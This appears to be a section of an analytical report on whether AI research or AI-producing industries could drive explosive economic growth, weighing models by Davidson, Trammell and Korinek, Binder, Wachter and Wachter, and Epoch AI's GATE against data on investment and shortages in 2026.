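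The fractions refer to tasks that people still do, so earlier automation doesn't count toward them. For comparison, Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, and in much of that work it assisted people without replacing them.

In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth explosive. But an economy just above that threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth rates, because the feedback is barely strong enough to sustain itself.

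In a faster example, AI does all software research and a small fraction of the tasks in the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues calculate that output could then become infinite within six years. In the simplified calculation, fully automating software research brings the sum to 1, which is the threshold. Automating 5% of tasks elsewhere adds about 0.3, so even a small fraction takes the sum above the threshold. A real economy can't produce infinite output, so the six years measure how quickly the feedback could build up while the model's assumptions held.

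The most important of those assumptions is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which rules out bottlenecks. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, an unlimited supply of AI workers for tasks that earn 13% of income would raise output by at most 15%. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for their weak links, the limit is 6%. At either value, the 13% threshold would have no special importance. Davidson and his co-authors describe their result as a statement about what is possible.

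### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop in AI research. A system could learn to make training programs run faster and faster while remaining poor at negotiating contracts or running a hospital ward.

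They therefore add a term to their condition for acceleration, which requires the strengths of the research feedback loops to add up to more than 1. The new term is the change in how much algorithmic improvements help with broad tasks, and it is negative if each improvement helps less than the one before. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the sum must still exceed 1 with this term included.

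In the earlier example, the feedback loops have a total strength of 1.2, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 15% when efficiency doubles. If every 1% gain in efficiency also reduces the effect of later gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total falls to 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and broad capabilities grow 7% more slowly after the doubling than before it. An AI laboratory's research would then accelerate while the usefulness of its products to customers improved more and more slowly.

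AI could improve faster at some tasks than others because computers can check some kinds of work quickly. For example, a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or check a formal proof. AI can try many solutions to such problems and learn from the results. Judging whether a business strategy was good is much harder and may take years. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

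Data from businesses fit this distinction but don't prove it. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI models improved enormously on tests during that period. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The gap between test results and productivity could mean that the tests reflect narrow capabilities, but firms also need time to adopt new tools, and many executives were describing years when the tools were much weaker.

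The two kinds of capability are also less distinct in practice than in the model. Computers can check much of the work in programming and mathematics, so even a narrow acceleration would strongly affect some industries. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might also discover one that learns new tasks from very few examples, and broad capabilities could then catch up quickly. The model can't show how likely such a discovery is, because the connection between algorithms and capabilities is one of its assumptions.

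### Research that needs data from the economy

Some knowledge comes only from doing things. An AI system that learned to repair boilers from records of past repairs would need records from many boilers, and a million AI researchers could not create more of those records. Trammell and Korinek suggest that information from real economic activity may be a complement to research, so that without enough of it, adding researchers eventually stops helping.

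They argue that AI models may have advanced so quickly in recent years because developers found ways to use the vast amount of text and images people had already put on the internet. Further large advances might require developers to collect, and keep updating, what people learn on the job.

If such data became the main bottleneck, AI research could not get far ahead of the economy. Suppose the returns to research in the research equation are 1 and useful data grow only as fast as output, at 3% a year. Technology that depends on those data would eventually also improve by only 3% a year, however many AI researchers worked on it. But firms record only a small part of what happens in them, so better recording could delay this slowdown by making the supply of data grow faster than the economy for a long time.

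AI could also come to need less data. Trammell and Korinek report that the amount of data needed to train an AI system to a given level has roughly halved every year. If people learn from about 10,000 times less data than AI systems do, closing the gap would take a little over 13 halvings. They conclude that AI could learn as efficiently as people within one to two decades.

Researchers disagree about whether apparent algorithmic progress in AI comes from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis finding that most algorithmic progress reduces the need for data, which suggests that data won't become a bottleneck. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some improvements to data, such as removing poor text from training material, may be possible only once. AI might produce some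 of the data itself by designing simulated tasks to practise on, though this is easiest where a computer can check the result.

Because AI research needs data, it also benefits more when AI is widely used. Firms that use AI for real work generate information about where it succeeds and fails. Developers can use this information to improve the system, which attracts more users. This feedback loop would be slower than one confined to a laboratory, but a shortage of data from the economy would not stop it in the same way, because wider use produces more of those data.

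### Whether faster innovation would pay

Another objection is that faster research could make innovation less profitable. In one group of growth models, a firm develops a better product to earn money from it until a competitor develops something better still. If automated research produced improvements every few weeks, each would be out of date before it repaid its cost, so firms would invest less in finding them. Trammell and Korinek point out that in these models the number of researchers was never the main limit on growth, so automating research may not raise the growth rate at all.

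Using AI to speed up research could even lower economic growth. In one model, innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Faster progress in that stage shortens the time a firm has to profit from success in the other, so firms put less effort into the other stage and overall growth falls.

The objection is weaker if AI makes innovations cheaper as well as more frequent, since a short period of profit can repay a small cost. It also matters less for research that governments and charities fund, or that firms do to lower their own costs. The objection gives some reason to expect automated research to raise growth by less than the simple equations imply, but less reason to expect no increase at all.

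### Research or broad automation as the main source of value

Many people who expect AI to transform the economy think research will be the main route. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which involve research in biology, neuroscience and economics. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the value will instead come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy.

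Part of their argument is that research and development has historically contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the past is a good guide, doubling the contribution of research would increase productivity growth by only a fifth.

But this kind of accounting can understate the importance of research. It counted much of the gain from computers in the late 1990s as a contribution from capital, even though research on chips had made computers cheap enough for firms to buy so many.

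Erdil and Barnett also point out that most of a researcher's work isn't pure reasoning. Researchers have to carry out plans on their own initiative, work with images and equipment as well as text, and keep track of a long project. By the time an AI system could do all of this, they argue, it could do most other jobs too. Those jobs make up a much larger part of the economy, so automating them would create more value than automating research alone.

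A critic replied that AI would eventually match people at everything. One of the essay's authors agreed but didn't see how this refuted the argument, since AI that can do everything can also do ordinary jobs.

The claim about timing is the weaker part. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, where AI is strongest, while cooking, nursing and building also require capable robots. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of AI research in August 2026, which suggests that AI is entering this work much faster than most other work. But the essay's claim is about full automation, and the remaining tasks may well need the same abilities as other jobs.

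The illustration with β at 3 supports Erdil and Barnett on the size of the effects. Fully automating production led to explosive growth with hardly any automation of research, while automating all research and no production did not. But the illustration doesn't show what would cause production to be automated. Research could account for a small part of AI's economic value and still determine how soon machines can do most other jobs.

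Trammell and Korinek argue that a temporary surge in research could lead to lasting explosive growth. If AI automated only research, technology would improve quickly for a while and then slow down. But machines that can do all production work are possible in principle, and faster research would bring them closer. If the surge lasted long enough to produce these machines, they would sustain explosive growth, which automated research alone could not do.

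A numerical example shows how much time a surge could save. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year, and machines able to do all production work require technology 50% more advanced than today's. At the present rate, they would arrive in about 41 years. Now suppose AI raises research effort tenfold and effort then stays constant, with λ at 1 and β at 3 as before. Technology at first improves by 10% a year, and the machines arrive after about 8 years, when technology is improving by 3% a year. If the machines required technology twice as advanced as today's, they would take about 23 years instead of 70.

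The example assumes that more research of any kind brings the machines closer. If the missing piece is a cheap robot hand, or data that only working robots can collect, faster progress in AI software may save much less time. But if a surge in research did bring the machines closer, national accounts might show little sign of it beforehand. Research is a small part of GDP, so output could keep growing at its usual rate during most of the surge and speed up only when machines began to take over production.

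## Whether the industries that produce AI could be the driving sector

Automated production needs machines, and the AI-producing industries would have to make them. Unlike AI research, these industries could become a large part of the economy. To drive a growth transition, they would have to keep expanding quickly without needing more and more money and workers from outside.

### The loop from revenue to new capacity

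AI companies pay suppliers for the chips, buildings and power that data centres need. Customers pay to use the AI systems that run in these data centres, and the companies can spend that revenue on more equipment. If AI systems could also do the work of making the equipment, the industries that produce AI would supply their own labour as well as their own funding.

| Step | State in late 2026 | What it needs from outside |
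|---|---|---|
| Money buys chips, buildings and power | Working, and growing fast | Profits from older businesses, loans, new shares |
| Suppliers turn the orders into data centres | Working, with shortages | Engineers, factory staff, construction crews |
| Data centres run AI systems | Largely automatic | Electricity and a small staff |
| AI systems earn revenue | Working, and growing fast | Customers, who earn most of their income elsewhere |
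| AI systems build more capacity | Mostly missing | Nearly all of the physical labour |

The first step increasingly relies on outside money. Epoch AI found that the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from spring 2023 to early 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment, grew by about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Two years later, it would be 1.9 times cash flow, and the companies would have to get nearly half of the money from reserves, lenders or shareholders.

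Oracle's capital expenditure reached 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web (2026), and its credit rating is one notch above junk. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. All five companies are still profitable, but company accounts spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, so a company can report a profit while spending more cash than it takes in.

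Even the companies' own cash comes mostly from outside the AI sector, much of it from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing. Investment is still much larger than revenue from AI services, so the loop will slow sharply if investors lose confidence before sales catch up.

People sometimes cite the growth of computing capacity as a sign that the loop already sustains itself. Epoch AI estimated that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. According to a newer estimate, published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity can grow faster than sales for a while, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow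 at that rate too.

Some of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled.

Neither doubling time shows that the sector is self-reproducing, since the number of smartphones also grew quickly even though smartphones don't build other smartphones. A self-reproducing sector would keep growing even if the number of people working for it stayed constant, and data centres can't yet grow that way.

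### How much labour the supply chain uses

The AI sector's share of GDP and the labour share of its whole supply chain would show whether this is changing. The labour share is the fraction of customers' spending on AI that ends up as wages anywhere in the chain, including at data centres, chip factories and copper mines. If the AI sector grew to more than half of GDP and its supply chain paid almost nothing in wages, most of the economy could expand without more workers, much as Britain's economy once became able to expand without more land.

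Neither automating the sector nor increasing its share of GDP would be enough alone. A fully automated sector at 1% of GDP hardly affects total growth. A sector at 60% of GDP that still pays out 40% of its revenue in wages would soon run short of people to hire.

A company's own payroll gives too low a figure for the supply chain, because the prices of the things it buys also include wages. Economists can trace these wages with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Suppose that for every $100 of sales, AI companies pay $10 in wages, keep $30 as profit and spend $60 on equipment. Equipment makers pay $40 in wages, keep $40 and spend $20 on parts from other equipment makers. Let L be the total wages behind $1 of equipment. Then

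L = 0.40 + 0.20 × L

so L is 0.50. The total for AI is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.40. AI companies spend only 10% of their revenue on wages, but 40% of what their customers pay goes to workers somewhere in the supply chain. With hundreds of industries, economists solve one such equation for each industry, all at the same time.

The available tables are poorly suited to AI. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the most recent detailed US tables cover 2017, before the AI boom. They also count chips and buildings as investment, so an economist would have to spread the cost of each over its years of use. US tables also leave out the wages that suppliers pay in Taiwan or South Korea.

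The labour share could also fall without any automation. If a shortage raised the price of the equipment in the example from $100 to $150, and equipment makers kept the same staff at the same wages, wages would fall from 50% to 33% of the price. Hours of work per unit of computing capacity would be a useful check. A low labour share can also hide a bottleneck. If only a few hundred people can service the machines that print chips, their pay is a negligible cost, but a shortage of them could limit production if the industry needed twice as many.

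Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the whole AI supply chain. Korinek and McKelvey's $23 billion figure for power and labour leaves out the people who design and make the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing AI models, but that also covers only one part of the chain.

### The case for an industrial explosion

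If machines could do all the work in the supply chain, its labour share would fall to zero. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that physical output could then double about every year. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that industrial robot arms have been strong and precise enough for decades. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

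Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all of its output, assuming full automation but no other new technology. This rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, extends the earlier formula for self-reproducing capital to many industries. The calculation covers 398 US industries and accounts for the materials, equipment and buildings each one needs, and how quickly its equipment and buildings wear out.

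If a single industry needs $1 of equipment, 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment for each $1 of yearly output, the remaining 50 cents can buy new equipment, and the industry grows by 50% a year. If it needs $2 of equipment instead, replacements rise to 20 cents, which leaves 40 cents for new equipment, and growth is 20%. Industries that need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output, such as electricity generation, therefore slow the whole economy down.

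The table gives the doubling times that follow from Binder's growth rates as he adds more realistic assumptions.

| Assumption added | Doubling time at current factory hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing power cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
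| New equipment and buildings take time to start working | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

A later part of the series, which allows production methods to change, estimates the doubling time at four to eight months before accounting for consumption.

In this economy, the industries that produce AI, narrowly defined, are small, with data centres accounting for 0.5% of output and robot manufacturing for 1.4%. Construction grows from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. AI makes the growth possible, but most of the expansion is in heavy industry.

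Binder also shows how a self-reproducing sector could start small and still transform the economy. In a simple model in the second part of the series, investors put a fixed fraction of GDP into an automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%. But the model assumes that the automated sector can make everything it needs from the start.

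His more detailed model starts from current US industries and keeps consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it's currently small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy production takes about four years to double, then about two years to double again.

These figures measure physical output, and Binder does not convert them into GDP. As in Rebelo's model, machines could multiply for decades while their prices fell so fast that their share of GDP stayed constant. Even so, a country whose factories and power stations doubled in number each year could produce far more of anything that doesn't need human labour.

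Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks. A 20-fold increase followed by ordinary growth would also be a level effect, though an enormous one. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by the time production has grown that much.

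The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that growth in models of this kind eventually fades if doubling the machines even slightly less than doubles output. This is true, but how soon it fades matters more. In the earlier example with a fixed resource, machines' share of income was 95%, and they could multiply 90-million-fold before growth stopped. If their share were 70%, they could multiply only 21-fold. The objection is therefore weak if automation is nearly complete but strong if it is partial.

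### Shortages of chips, power, builders and robots

Today's loop, in which people do the work, ran into shortages in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that memory had risen to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. By the third quarter, computer prices were rising after decades of decline.

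People disagree about whether chips would also hold back a fully automated economy. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that the difficulty of doubling their output every year might be the main limit. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that starting more factories at once can make up for long construction times. He also acknowledged that he hadn't examined chips in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector in his data. An industry table groups ordinary chip plants with those that need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. Another reader suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be hard to expand, but that older types would be much easier.

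So far, shortages haven't stopped the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In Binder's model, the power industry grows more slowly than other industries because it needs so much equipment and is already large. Fuel is also a problem, since Binder estimates that building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Switching to nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.4 years, and switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to 1.5 years. Binder later agreed with a reader that four hours isn't enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic.

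Construction delays also lengthen the doubling time, which would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years if money invested in buildings took two years to become productive. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder expects automated crews to build one in three to six months.

Data centres currently compete with other projects for construction workers. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that real spending on equipment unrelated to AI has barely risen in two years. Housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, which the article attributes to high interest rates. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in the past year. Many analysts think AI spending caused most of that rise, though the article's author isn't sure.

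This displacement lowers growth in the rest of the economy, which offsets part of the AI sector's contribution. It also shows that the sector still draws on a limited pool of workers. Rising prices alone wouldn't rule out an industrial explosion, because Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work at the start of one. A clearer sign of an explosion would be construction increasing rapidly without a matching increase in the number of builders.

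Robots are furthest from meeting the argument's requirements. Binder writes that humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and he assumes a price of $30,000 under mass production. He cites an Epoch AI analysis that finds production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030, but only if demand rises very suddenly. The robots would also need AI that can control them well. Binder concedes that current AI systems aren't close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

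### What the companies' investment implies

Another approach is to infer investors' expectations from the large amounts they spend. Wachter and Wachter use a model with two sectors, AI and everything else. AI productivity occasionally jumps, while the rest of the economy never changes. Each company invests until another dollar of equipment earns just enough to cover depreciation and investors' required return. The AI sector's ideal amount of equipment is therefore proportional to its productivity.

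They use the five companies' investment in 2022, $155 billion, as the starting point. If equipment loses 25% of its value each year and this spending only replaced what wore out, the companies had $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they are expected to invest $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that amount. Let m be the factor by which productivity jumped. Over four years, the companies must replace a quarter of their old equipment, expand the total by a factor of m, and then replace a quarter of the larger total three times:

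3.95 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m

This gives an m of about 2.7. With a smaller jump, the investment would lose money.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If total output before the first jump is 100, the model's AI sector produces about 3.1 of it. The first jump raises AI output to about 8.4 and total output to about 105. With one more jump, AI output reaches 23 and total output 120. With two more, AI output reaches 61 and total output 158.

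| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the last scenario, but its detailed results and abstract give 58.) Even in the last scenario, AI adds an average of only about 8 percentage points a year to growth, well short of explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as forecasts.

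The moderate scenario produces a one-time jump (a level effect). Lasting faster growth comes from an assumed 4% chance of another jump in each year after 2030. The 4% was chosen because it makes the AI sector grow by about 7% a year on average, which matches the dividend growth implied by share prices. But those prices cover the whole US stock market, so applying that growth rate to AI alone is questionable. In 44% of the simulations, no further jump happens between 2030 and 2050.

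The result also depends on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If only half was, and the other half continued unchanged, the same calculation gives jumps of 4.4 instead of 2.7. Extra growth in the moderate scenario would still be about 5%, because the companies add the same amount of equipment, but in the singularity scenario it would rise from 58% to about 130%. The estimate for the moderate scenario is therefore much more reliable than those for the other two.

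All of this assumes that investors are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that investment shows only what managers believe, and they compare the risk of a bubble to the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Companies may also invest too much because each hopes to win the whole market, so Wachter and Wachter calculated the jump for each company as if all its rivals would fail. The results range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so that hope alone wouldn't explain the spending. But if some of the companies fail, the AI sector will end up with less equipment and GDP will grow less.

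The year 2027 accounts for 44% of the total, but no company has yet published a spending plan for it. If the companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the implied jump would fall from 2.7 to 2.4, so uncertainty about 2027 spending matters less than whether customers will pay.

In the model, the AI sector's annual output rises by nearly $1.5 trillion, from $870 billion before the first jump to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. Korinek and McKelvey put AI GDP at $250 billion in 2025, and it would reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 if it kept growing by 145% a year. The comparison is rough, because their figure covers only the United States and the companies invest worldwide. But it suggests that the investment pays off only if recent growth continues for about two more years.

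The model also adds AI output to other output as if the two were perfect substitutes. With the earlier formula and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a roughly 20-fold increase in the AI sector's volume would raise total output by only about 3%, instead of 58%, and the sector's revenue would fall. Investors who expected revenue to fall wouldn't have paid for the data centres, so those who did pay are betting on demand for AI as well as on its technical progress.

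### A model in which output pays for computing power

Wachter and Wachter start with the investment that companies have made and infer how productive AI must be. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much investment would be best, given assumptions about technology. In this model, the economy spends part of its output on computing power to train and run AI systems. The systems automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Adjustment costs in the model make very rapid expansion more expensive.

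*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth reaches these rates even though tasks in the model are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

Growth can be as fast as 20% a year for a while because AI is taking over new tasks. Under Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, unlimited machine labour for 30% of tasks would multiply the total work done by about 1.7, or by 2.5 if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If output rose in proportion, growth at that rate would last only three to five years unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

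The standard version of GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, so they added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, the model still predicts growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation.

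GATE conflicts with the evidence mainly on investment. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 65 times what the five companies invested. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so in the model even very large spending is worthwhile if it brings full automation sooner. Adding the first two frictions lowers the best level of investment to about 15% of world output, still roughly 40 times what the companies spent.

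Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large, but they treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also note that the model may be wrong because it leaves out the robots needed for manual work, the time firms take to adopt new technology, and companies' market power. It also leaves out factors that would make growth faster, such as general improvements in productivity and AI research that accelerates without more chips.

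The shortages of 2026 suggest that GATE makes expansion too easy. The five companies' planned investment of $755 billion for the year is about 3% of the model's recommended investment for 2025, yet demand for chips had already outgrown supply.
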